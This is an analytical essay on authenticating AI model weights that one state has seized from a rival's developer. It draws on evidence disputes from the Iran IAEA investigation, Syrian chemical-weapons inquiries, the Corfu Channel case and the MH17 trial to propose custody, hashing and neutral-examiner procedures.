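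In another part of the investigation, a member state let the agency examine files from computers seized from a nuclear smuggling network. The files included documents also found in Libya, along with newer versions. One was an updated electronic version of a paper on making uranium metal parts. Iran admitted receiving a 15-page document on this subject, and Pakistan confirmed that it had an identical one. Such matches work much like a reference hash, because they connect seized files to copies that the seizing state did not supply.

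The agency concluded that the information as a whole was "overall, credible", but did not certify any single page. In May 2008 it could not demonstrate a link between the alleged uranium project and the missile project, and somebody later showed it documents that established one. A sceptic could suspect that the supplier had fabricated them to fill the gap. A hash of the whole collection, lodged with a neutral body in 2005, could have shown whether the documents existed by then.

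### Iran's reply

Iran answered in May 2008 with a 117-page assessment, in which it confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations but dismissed the allegations as based on "forged" documents and "fabricated" data. Most of its arguments concerned form and format. The agency replied that the accurate details were a reason to take the documents seriously. Real names alone are weak evidence, since a competent forger would use them, but a correct detail that few outsiders could have known would be much stronger evidence.

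Iran also complained that it had seen only electronic versions and had no copies it could use to prove a forgery, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). The agency regretted that it could not provide copies. An American source told Porter that the United States feared Iranian security officers would recognise somebody's handwriting. A seizing party that let the accused state watch tests of a model but refused it a copy would invite the same complaint.

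The agency then asked Iran to say which parts of the documents were true and which were fabricated. The request was reasonable but would be awkward for any accused state, because each part it confirms makes the rest more believable. The agency also offered to discuss ways for Iran to show that the work was not nuclear without revealing conventional military secrets. By September 2008, Iran had not supplied the information.

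### One letter in two versions

The most specific argument over forgery concerned a one-page letter. In May 2003, an engineering firm wrote to Kimia Maadan, an Iranian company, about a control system for industrial machinery. The copy in the intelligence collection had handwritten notes that, according to Porter's source, referred to the missile work. In January 2008, Iran gave the agency the same letter without any notes.

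Olli Heinonen, then the agency's head of safeguards, acknowledged the difference at a briefing for member states the next month. He described the intelligence copy as "identical to that provided by Iran, with the addition of handwritten notes". Porter covered the dispute for Inter Press Service in a story published by Common Dreams as *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009). He wrote that the agency confirmed in August 2009 that it had seen the original, and argued that this showed a direct link between the documentation and Iran. Porter objected that the letter itself had nothing to do with weapons.

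Both arguments have some force. Iran's copy showed that whoever supplied the intelligence had obtained a genuine Iranian letter, but it did not show who had written the notes. A senior IAEA official suggested that Iran might have whited them out, or that there had been two originals and somebody had written on the other one. Porter plainly favours the forgery explanation and relies heavily on anonymous officials and Iran's ambassador, but Heinonen's briefing supports the central fact that the two versions differed.

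An accused developer could likewise offer its own copy of the model for comparison. As with the letter, the comparison would show where the two versions differed but not which side had made the change.

Iran's ambassador also pointed out that the supposedly top-secret papers had no security markings and that letters from defence officials lacked government seals. The senior official agreed about the markings but told Porter that this was "not a killer argument", since the supplying states might have removed them. Removing them would have damaged those states' own evidence. An intelligence service that deletes user names from a model's logs to protect an agent also risks damaging its evidence, unless it keeps the untouched originals and records each deletion.

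Objections to the form of evidence can be decisive. In 2003 the IAEA showed that documents about an alleged uranium sale by Niger to Iraq were fabricated by comparing their form, format, contents and signatures with other correspondence. The American government had used the alleged sale in its case for invading Iraq, so states accused later could also cite the episode in their own defense.

### When the objection is to the source

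According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, the IAEA's final assessment in December 2015 found that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. The assessment also found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. The agency's board voted unanimously to close the investigation, but closing it was also a condition for carrying out that year's nuclear deal. Iran disputed some of the findings and maintained that its studies had civilian or conventional military purposes.

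A new investigation began in 2018, after Israel stole an archive of documents from Iran and shared it with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors visited three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020, and their samples showed that processed uranium had been present at all three. Iran could no longer respond just by calling documents forged, because the inspectors had collected the samples themselves.

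Iran sets out its current position in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a note of 3 June that the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/1297. Iran argues that the information available to the agency "cannot include data received from the intelligence service of a third party" with ill intentions, meaning Israel. It calls photographs from that source unreliable and other documents fabricated. It offers sabotage as another explanation for the uranium particles at two sites, Turquzabad and Varamin. It says that its security authorities have found clues to this and that further documents could follow.

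Better custody cannot answer an objection to the source, because even a perfect log of every drive would have been kept by the enemy. The objection has some merit, since a hostile service has a motive to forge, but a state that accepted it as a rule would have to reject almost all covertly copied weights, whatever they contained. In the same note, Iran also disputes the agency's account of how containers left Turquzabad and describes Varamin as a former sodium sulphate operation. Inspectors can test specific claims like these, unlike a general refusal to believe a rival.

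The sabotage claim is an accusation that evidence was planted. It would be easier to make about a data centre, where intruders could have placed the model or even trained it. A countersigned hash would not refute the accusation, but electricity records and staff correspondence from months of training might.

### Samples that somebody else collected

Chemical investigators often reach a site after other people have taken samples. In *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis*, the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs lets them accept the existing analysis, retest the earlier samples, or take new ones. It also asks them to include the earlier samples or results in the investigation record, and to keep custody of their own samples until they are destroyed.

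In 2013, a UN mission had to judge contested evidence of chemical weapons use in Syria. According to the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013), member states reported 16 incidents. The mission investigated seven and concluded that chemical weapons had been used in five, though its confidence varied considerably across those five.

At Ghouta, the mission took its own samples within days and found "clear and convincing evidence", as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes. At Jobar, the Syrian government was the accuser and had taken blood from its own soldiers. The mission used DNA to confirm whose blood it was, and the samples tested positive for signs of sarin, a nerve agent. About a month later, the mission took new blood from the same four patients, and one of these samples also tested positive.

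The mission called this evidence consistent with probable use. But according to Al-Bab's *Sarin in Syria* (2013), the mission could not connect the victims to the alleged event and site because it lacked environmental samples under its own chain of custody and primary information on the weapon. DNA evidence, like an ancestry test on model weights, can tie a sample to its source even when early custody is poor, but it doesn't show what happened at a particular place.

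The finding on Khan Al Asal was weaker still. EA WorldView's *The Conclusions of the Final Report of the UN Mission* reproduces the mission's conclusion that credible information supported the allegation, but that it could not independently verify a release there without samples kept under chain of custody. In the invented case, a neutral body could grade its findings similarly, and might find that a model is probably genuine without finding that it came from the named server.

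According to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission's account of a press conference, a reporter asked why nobody from the opposition had gone with the two Syrian officials who accompanied samples to a laboratory in Europe. An escort from the accused state makes it harder for that state to claim that the evidence was swapped, but other parties may suspect the escort.

In April 2017 a sarin attack struck Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town. Al-Bab (2017) reports that OPCW investigators could not get there soon after the attack to collect samples, so they relied partly on material from others. According to Pressenza, Russia's representative, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the investigators had not visited the scene or maintained a chain of custody for samples from third parties.

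The custody objection was correct, but it did not overturn the finding that somebody had used sarin. Both the rebels and the Syrian government had provided environmental samples. According to The Century Foundation, these tested identically and matched the OPCW's own biomedical samples, which helped dispel the doubts about custody. A forger would have had to deceive or recruit people on both sides of the war. Russia's representative accepted that "sarin or a similar agent was used there".

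The agreement did not cover who was responsible, since Syria could accept that there was sarin in the town and still deny dropping it. Later in 2017, Russia vetoed a draft resolution for a 30-day extension of the joint UN and OPCW body that assigned blame for such attacks. Twelve of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it, two voted against and one abstained, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *The End of OPCW-UN mechanism. What Stands Behind the Russian "No"?*. The vote concerned the body's mandate, so it is only indirect evidence of what those twelve members thought about the samples.

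A new OPCW team later set out to name those responsible. Its first report covered attacks in March 2017 at Ltamenah, another town that investigators had been unable to visit soon afterwards. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* describes how the sarin's chemical signature pointed to a Syrian laboratory and flight data to Syrian military aircraft. OPCW (2020) explains that the team followed the organisation's custody procedures, "supplemented as appropriate", and based its conclusions on how all the information fitted together. The team still worked this way in January 2026, when it drew on more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples, according to OPCW (2026).

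### Evidence from an unlawful search

A state can break the law to obtain genuine evidence. In its 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction, treated the legality of obtaining evidence separately from whether the evidence was genuine. Mines had damaged two British destroyers in Albanian waters in October 1946 and killed more than 40 sailors. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent and found 22 mines.

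Britain argued that it had needed to secure the evidence before anyone could remove it. An intelligence service that copied weights would probably make the same argument. The Court rejected it and held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, but imposed no penalty beyond that declaration.

The Court nevertheless used what the sweep had found. The damage to the ships was consistent with the type of mine the navy had recovered, and the channel had been considered safe after earlier sweeps. The Court dismissed as too improbable the theory that somebody had laid the mines after the explosions, which was in effect a claim that the evidence had been planted. By 11 votes to five, it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge.

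The Court also accepted that a state often can't obtain direct proof from territory its opponent controls, so it allowed more use of circumstantial evidence, provided that the conclusion left no room for reasonable doubt. This would help a seizing party that had no access to the developer's records. But the judgment set no general rule on unlawfully obtained evidence, and a rival state may never agree to appear before the Court.

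### Persuading third states and persuading the accused

In both the Iranian and Syrian cases, investigators relied on some evidence for which they lacked unbroken custody. Third states had more reason to believe the evidence when separate lines of it agreed, especially if those lines came from people with opposed interests or from the investigators' own work. In November 2011, soon after the IAEA published its annex, its board expressed "deep and increasing concern" about Iran. Alliances and trade also influence such votes, so it is hard to say how much the evidence contributed.

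Custody still affected how much investigators were willing to conclude. The UN mission's findings were weaker where it had no samples under its own control. For seized weights, a witnessed hash or a matching copy from a third party might therefore let investigators reach a firmer finding than "probably genuine", even if most governments already believed the accusation.

None of this evidence persuaded Iran or Syria to admit the main charge. Iran gave the IAEA enough information for a final assessment only when the 2015 nuclear deal required it to cooperate. Albania didn't settle its compensation debt to Britain until the 1990s, more than 40 years after losing in court. A party that seizes model weights should therefore not judge its success by whether the accused state confesses.

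Evidence can still force an accused state to change its explanation. Iran confirmed parts of documents it called forged, and Syria accepted the presence of sarin. An accused AI developer might similarly deny that a model exists, then claim it is an old experiment within the agreed limit. Third states can check that claim against the file's size and the model's training records.

### Where weights differ from papers and samples

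| | Secret documents | Chemical samples | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A scan can lose ink, paper and seals | Laboratories divide a limited quantity | Every copy can be identical |
| Testing | Experts judge whether the plans would work | Laboratories identify the substance | Anyone with a complete copy and enough hardware can run the model |
| Going back to the source | The accused state may hold the originals | Traces can survive cleaning | Overwritten files may leave nothing to copy |

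A model file contains no handwriting that could identify someone, so a seizing party has less excuse for refusing to give the accused state a copy, although it may still worry about leaks and protecting its source.

A laboratory can run a seized model to test whether it does what the seizing party claims, which settles an argument that documents often leave open. Sandia National Laboratories simulated the Iranian missile plans and concluded that none of them would have worked, according to a 2006 *Washington Post* story that Porter describes. People could then disagree about whether the plans were bad engineering, early drafts or fakes.

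A cleanup can remove evidence of model weights more completely than evidence of nuclear work. Iran cleared the Lavisan-Shian site in 2003 and 2004, and carried out extensive building work at Parchin, a military site, after the IAEA asked for access in 2012. Samples from Parchin in 2015 still contained man-made uranium particles, although the agency could not determine what had happened there. A developer that overwrites its files and shreds the drives leaves no comparable residue of the model. Taking the samples again, the third option in the UN guidance, may therefore become impossible within hours of an accusation, and inspectors would have to look for backups, logs or copies that the developer had sent elsewhere.

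## Assembling a dossier that a rival state can check

A developer can overwrite its files within hours of an accusation, so the seizing party may have to make its whole case with the copy and papers it already has. It should write the dossier for the accused state's best expert, who will attack the weakest document. The documents should follow the order in which that expert would use them, starting with the exact claim.

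### The documents and who signs them

| Document | Who signs it | Reply it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | A minister or ambassador who can speak for the government | None, but it fixes what the other documents must prove |
| Acquisition report | The people who made the copy, and the hosts if they were present | The file changed before the first hash, or came from elsewhere |
| Manifest with the dated first hash | The clerk and at least one outside witness | The file changed in custody |
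| Custody log | Everyone who gave or received the drives | The file changed in custody |
| Test protocol and raw results | Each laboratory for its own results, and the neutral body for the protocol's date | The tests are wrong |
| Comparisons with outside records | Whoever kept each record, and the examiner who compared it | The file changed before the first hash, or came from elsewhere |
| Known gaps | The official who signed the claim | All four, by limiting what the government claims |
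| Terms of access to the weights | The neutral body and the key holders | All four, by letting the rival check |

The claim should consist of separate sentences, each of which could be true if the others were false. In the inspection version of the invented case, four of them might be that the file with root hash R holds a trillion parameters, that it was on server X at 14:20 UTC on 3 March, that the developer trained it, and that the training exceeded the agreed limit. If each sentence had a 90% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only

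0.9⁴ = 66%

A government that makes only the combined accusation lets its rival defeat the whole of it by refuting one part.

ISO defines a "digital evidence copy" as a copy that includes both the evidence and a means of verifying it. Each copy of the weights should therefore come with the manifest, the written rules for calculating R, and the source code of a program that calculates it. An expert who has to guess the order of the shards may get a different root from the same file and report a mismatch in good faith.

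Laboratories have no good reason to leave out raw results, which take up little space. If three laboratories each ask five coded packages 400 questions, and each answer is 500 tokens long, the answers total three million tokens. Storing each token's number and probability in eight bytes takes 24 MB. The answers may contain real instructions for a weapon, so the neutral body can hold them and let approved experts read them on site.

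Anyone who supplies an outside record should state when they made it, how they stored it and whether they have any ties to the seizing party. The list of gaps should include missing signatures, failed tests, and every document the government withholds, with the reason for withholding it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise want investigators to report what they could not access. They also advise treating techniques such as weight comparison as indicators, not automatic proof.

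In the criminal trial over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, the judges had to address complaints about the case file. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the prosecutors were wrong to leave the judges to decide whether certain documents belonged in the file. But the judges also expected the defence to do more than suggest that the investigators might be hiding evidence that would help its case. If the seizing party lists what it withheld, the accused state can ask for particular documents.

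The next table starts from the four replies and gives the limits of each answer.

| Reply | Document | What it settles | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody changed the file in custody | Manifest, custody log | The file is the same as at the first hash | Who has read or copied it since |
| Somebody altered or swapped the file before the first hash | Acquisition report, outside records | A root countersigned at the server excludes this; a match with archived answers excludes a swap or a crude alteration | Without a countersigned root, changes that affect only rare answers |
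| The file came from somewhere else | Acquisition report, outside records | A countersigned report places the file on the server; archived answers link it to the developer's service | Who trained the model, and who put it on the server |
| The tests are wrong | Protocol, raw results, laboratory reports | The file behaves as reported | Whether it behaved that way before the copying |

Some of the accused in the MH17 case had suggested outside court that somebody had tampered with the images and recordings. The District Court of The Hague answered that nobody could have fabricated so many different types of evidence so quickly and consistently without leaving a trace. Experts from countries outside the conflict had looked for traces and found none. For one set of photographs, the Netherlands Forensic Institute had examined the camera and memory card as well as the pictures, and the Dutch weather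 service had checked the time.

This argument applies only in part to a dossier about weights, because the seizing party writes most of the documents itself and, in the covert version, has had months to make them consistent. Documents from outsiders should therefore count for much more, and the dossier should label each item with who produced it. The MH17 prosecutors did this with material from Ukraine's security service, which belonged to one side of the conflict. The court found that the labels had encouraged caution and further checks.

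### How much a covert service has to disclose

An intelligence service may refuse to say where, when or how it copied the weights, because the answer could expose an agent or show the developer which weakness to fix. The service can disclose its full acquisition record, show the record only to a neutral examiner, or keep it secret and rely on tests of the weights.

If the service discloses everything, it can claim at most that it copied this file from server X on a stated date. The accused state can compare each account name, command and time with its own logs, and outsiders can ask a carrier whether about 2 TB left the data centre that night. But the service wrote the record alone, so its claim about the server is unproven until an outside record confirms it. Full disclosure is most realistic when the service has nothing left to protect, for example because its agent has defected or the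 developer has already found the intrusion.

The United Nations has a published practice for the middle course, in which an independent reviewer sees secret evidence even if nobody else may. People and organisations on the Security Council's sanctions list for ISIL and Al-Qaida can ask an independent Ombudsperson to review their listing, and the Ombudsperson needs to see the secret information behind it to judge it. The United Nations lists two formal agreements for such access, with Austria and Romania, and arrangements with 19 other states, including the United States. It lists Syria separately, as sharing information case by case, and does not list Russia or China.

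The two formal agreements entered into force long after they were dated, Austria's after 13 months and Romania's after almost 18. States that want a neutral examiner for seized weights should therefore agree on the terms before they have a dispute.

A state with an interest in a sanctions case can request the Ombudsperson's report, which it may receive with confidential parts removed. States made seven such requests in one reporting period, of which the sanctions committee had approved six and one was pending (United Nations, 2017). An examiner of seized weights could similarly write a full report for the seizing party and a redacted one for everyone else.

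The MH17 investigators tried a version of this with American intelligence. The United States would not release data from its missile-detection systems, but issued a written statement placing the launch about six kilometres south of the town of Snizhne. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data*, American officials then briefed a Dutch national prosecutor and showed him classified documents. He concluded that the secret sources supported the statement, although he had not seen all the underlying data. The New Daily (2020) reports that the Americans told the prosecutors they could provide nothing beyond the statement.

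In the reasons they read out, the judges relied on photographs, a witness, satellite images and intercepted calls to identify the launch site, and did not mention the American statement. The prosecutor's check may have helped the investigators, but he worked for the state bringing the case, and an accused state would want a say in who does the checking.

For seized weights, the check could work as follows:

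1. On the day of the copying, the service writes its record and lodges a hash of it with a neutral body, concealed by a random number. The examiner can later confirm that nobody has rewritten the record.
2. Both states choose the examiner from a list they agreed on before the dispute, and each can strike out names.
3. The examiner reads the record on the service's premises and questions the officers, as the IAEA questioned the state that supplied the files on Iran.
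4. The examiner answers a fixed list of questions with "yes", "no" or "not shown". They might ask whether the named server belonged to the developer, whether the times fit the dates of the files, and whether anybody ran training software on the copy.
5. The examiner publishes the answers, with a list of what the service refused to show.

The strongest claim is then that an examiner acceptable to both sides found the record consistent with a copy from the developer's server. Suppose a genuine record would pass this check 90% of the time and a forged one 30% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the file is genuine by

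0.9 / 0.3 = 3

A factor of 3 turns even odds into three to one, or 75%. The gain is useful, but it is modest because an intelligence service can train its officers to tell a false story. If the examiner would approve any record from a friendly government, the factor is 1 and the exercise is worthless.

If the service discloses no record, it can rely only on the weights and whatever outsiders kept. Archived answers or a test of ancestry may link the file to the developer. If they do, the service can claim at most that the file existed by the date of its first hash and is the developer's model or a close relative of it. If not, the service can claim only that such a model exists and behaves as reported. It should not name a server in either case, because nobody could check the name.

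### The two completed dossiers

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's fictional report on a financial adviser's assistant grades each finding by how much access the investigators had. In a dispute between states, it is better to grade findings by whose word the reader has to trust. A claim is "established" if a hostile expert can confirm it without trusting the seizing party. It is "supported" if the evidence makes it clearly more likely but a specific innocent explanation remains. Otherwise it is "unproved".

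The inspectors' dossier contains a sheet showing the root R. Hosts and inspectors signed the sheet at the server at 14:20 UTC on 3 March, and the accused state and a neutral depository each received a sealed copy that day. The inspectors also took the checkpoints, training data and logs for the last segment of training, and a rerun of that segment came within the agreed tolerance. All three laboratories identified the seized model among the decoys. The list of gaps includes eleven hours for which drive W-01 has no custody signature, with a note that this gap affects confidentiality but not integrity.

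The covert dossier begins with a copy that the service says it finished on 10 January. It lodged the first hash with a neutral embassy on 20 June, 161 days later. In July, two customers of the developer's public service, in different countries and with no known ties to the seizing party, handed over answers they had saved and dated the previous autumn and never published. Output from the seized weights differed from these answers at 23 of 10,000 tokens. The laboratories had expected about 20 differences from a genuine copy and 200 from an altered one. A neutral examiner read the acquisition record but did not learn who had helped the service get in. The three laboratories picked out this model as well.

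| Claim | Inspectors' dossier | Covert dossier |
|---|---|---|
| The file has not changed since the first hash | Established | Established |
| It did not change between the copying and the first hash | Established | Supported |
| It was on the named server | Established | Supported |
| It has a trillion parameters that affect its answers | Established | Established |
| It gives expert help with a forbidden weapon | Established | Established |
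| It gave that help before anybody copied it | Established | Unproved |
| The developer's public service ran it or a close relative | Unproved | Established |
| The developer trained it | Supported | Supported |
| Its training exceeded the agreed limit | Supported | Supported |
| The accused government knew about it | Unproved | Unproved |

The covert dossier has one advantage, which is evidence of use. The customers' answers show that a service was running the model or something very close to it, whereas the inspectors found a file in storage and have no evidence that anyone used it. This grade depends on the customers' honesty, so having two of them helps. If the accused state discredits one, and the other supplied half the answers, the laboratories would expect 10 disagreements in the remaining 5,000 tokens for a genuine copy and 100 for an altered one, with standard deviations of about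 3 and 10. They could still tell the two copies apart easily.

The late hash weakens the weapon charge most, because the service had 161 days in which it could have trained the model on dangerous text. The seizing party should therefore report the weapon tests separately from the charge about the limit, with their own grade. If the examiner had not seen the acquisition record, the claim about the server would also drop to "unproved".

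Neither dossier establishes that the developer trained the model, because intruders could have trained or planted it. Dated electricity records or snapshots from the chips could raise the grade, but the accused state holds them in both versions. In the covert version, the claim about the training limit rests on a comparison of abilities, so only a large excess would support it.

Showing that the government knew requires other evidence, such as orders, payments or staff from a ministry, because the weights and their custody record are irrelevant to that question.

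### How the accused state can test the dossier

An accused state may refuse every test because it fears that taking part will look like an admission. The terms of access should therefore specify that examining a copy, naming a laboratory or supplying a record admits nothing. The state can then check the file while still maintaining that all of it is forged.

The rival state's least risky step is to examine its own sealed copy. It can recalculate the root, repeat the published tests and look for signs of conversion or further training without telling anyone. In the covert version it has no copy yet, and may have to send experts to a guarded site if the key holders won't release one. It can also name one of the laboratories, strike names from the list of examiners, and propose decoys for the blind tests. These steps reveal almost nothing about its own AI programme.

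The accused state reveals more by submitting its own records, but this is the best way to refute a claim about a server. Access logs, purchase records or the developer's entries in a treaty register could show that the server was switched off on the day in question, or that it held a different model. The state should hand over the originals early, with their hashes. Russia gave the MH17 investigators only low-resolution copies of satellite images it had shown at a press conference. In March 2020, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service, it replied that it had not retained the images of Zaroshchenske, the area the defence argued the missile had come from. On the day it makes its accusation, the seizing party can guard against this by sending a list of records to preserve.

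If an event is missing from the accused state's records, that is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. The New Daily reports that one expert thought Russia could easily have removed a missile from its radar data, and that nobody could have detected the removal afterwards. A developer can also delete lines from a server log without being detected, unless an outsider holds earlier hashes of the log.

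The accused state may also want its own experts to testify. In the MH17 trial, the defence relied on Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that designs and makes the type of missile involved. The District Court of The Hague accepted that the company's representative had expertise but not that he was independent. It noted that the Russian authorities had repeatedly presented evidence that was forged or showed clear signs of tampering. The court would still have given weight to the company's findings if they had been transparent, verifiable and reproducible. A neutral body could apply the same test to experts from both governments, since the seizing party's experts are no more independent.

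The boldest option is to produce a different file and claim that it is the original model, which the seizing party then altered. In the inspection version, the countersigned root settles the matter at once. In the covert version, the laboratories can run both files on the customers' 10,000 tokens and look only at the tokens where the outputs differ.

Suppose the two files differ on 180 tokens, and that each time the customers' record agrees with one file or the other. If both files were equally close to the model behind the service, each would be right about 90 times, with a standard deviation of

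√(180 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 6.7

If the seized file is right 170 times, its score is 12 standard deviations above 90, and the rival file is the altered one, or at least a different version. If the rival file is right 170 times, the seizing party has to explain why that file matches the archived answers better than its own. If each is right about 90 times, the examiners can't use the archived answers to decide between them and have to turn to checkpoints and optimizer states.

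If the accused state offers a rival file, it concedes that the developer had some model of this kind. It can limit what else it reveals by giving the neutral body an encrypted file to test at a guarded site and allowing it to publish only the counts.

The neutral body should publish the accused state's replies alongside the accusation. The MH17 judges criticised the Dutch prosecutors for publishing a presentation of their evidence online during the trial, partly because it did not mention the defence's detailed arguments.

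### If the accused state refuses

If the accused state refuses to take part, the neutral body can go ahead without it, but should not treat the refusal as a confession. A state may refuse because it is guilty, because it does not recognise the procedure, or because it has unrelated secrets in the same data centre. If guilty states refuse 90% of the time and innocent ones 60%, a refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.5.

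A neutral body should give a state's refusal more weight when the test would have been quick and private. A state has a plausible security reason to keep foreign inspectors out of its computers, but a much weaker one for refusing to say whether the sealed copy in its own safe matches the published root, because a technician can check that in less than an hour without revealing anything.

In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights continued without Russia, which did not take part in the final stage. The court found that Russia had broken its duty to cooperate, and drew inferences from independent monitors' limited access. But it still required proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it had a vast body of evidence from other sources. Likewise, an accused state's refusal to cooperate should not be enough to raise a finding about seized weights from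 "supported" to "established".

A state can also hinder an investigation by refusing to cooperate. According to the court's summary, Russia's failure to cooperate materially affected the international team investigating MH17 as it tried to complete its inquiry into the role of Russian forces and senior politicians. In the covert dossier, a refusal to hand over electricity records would leave the origin of the training rated "supported", perhaps permanently.

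### What a domestic court would ask

In American federal courts, a qualified person's certificate can authenticate data copied from a device, storage medium or file, without the need to call a witness. Under Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, reproduced in Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*, that person must certify that a "process of digital identification" has confirmed the copy, which in practice usually means comparing hashes. The party offering the copy must also give the other side notice. Rule 902(13) allows the same for records that a machine generates by a process that produces accurate results, and might cover the automatic transcript of the copying.

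Under Rule 902(14), a technician from the inspection could certify that drive W-01 has the same root as the files on server X. An intelligence officer could certify the same about a covert copy, but he would have to identify the source he compared it with, which his service wants to hide. Either certificate would show only that the copy matches its source.

The official notes to Rule 902, printed in the U.S. Code (2014), explain that these shortcuts exist partly because forgery is very unlikely in the situations they cover. Even so, the notes add that "in no instance is the opposite party foreclosed from disputing authenticity". Forgery is much more likely in a dispute between rival governments, so a treaty that borrowed the American shortcut would need to keep the right to object.

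An American certificate is persuasive partly because a person who signs a false one risks prosecution, and because a judge can order disclosure and exclude evidence. No equivalent authority binds states in general. An officer who signs a false certificate on his government's instructions has little to fear from that government's prosecutors. ISO/IEC 27037 does not provide such an authority, because it defers to national law. International courts depend on consent that a state may withdraw. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, could find Russia in breach only for events up to 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

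International bodies also apply different standards of proof. The UN commission of inquiry on Ukraine looked for "reasonable grounds" to conclude that something had happened. Two expert missions for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe used a similar standard, and considered it met when at least two credible primary sources independently confirmed a fact. The European Court of Human Rights gave considerable weight to the factual findings of the commission and the missions, but applied its own, stricter standard before it found Russia in breach.

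The covert dossier would fail the two-source test for its claim about the server. The service's record is the only primary source for that claim, because the examiner only read the record and the customers never saw the machine. A carrier's log of the transfer could be a second source if it showed the right address and time. An agreement on AI should state which standard applies to each kind of claim, who may certify a hash, and what happens to someone who certifies a false one. Otherwise, each government will choose its own standard after it has seen who is accused.
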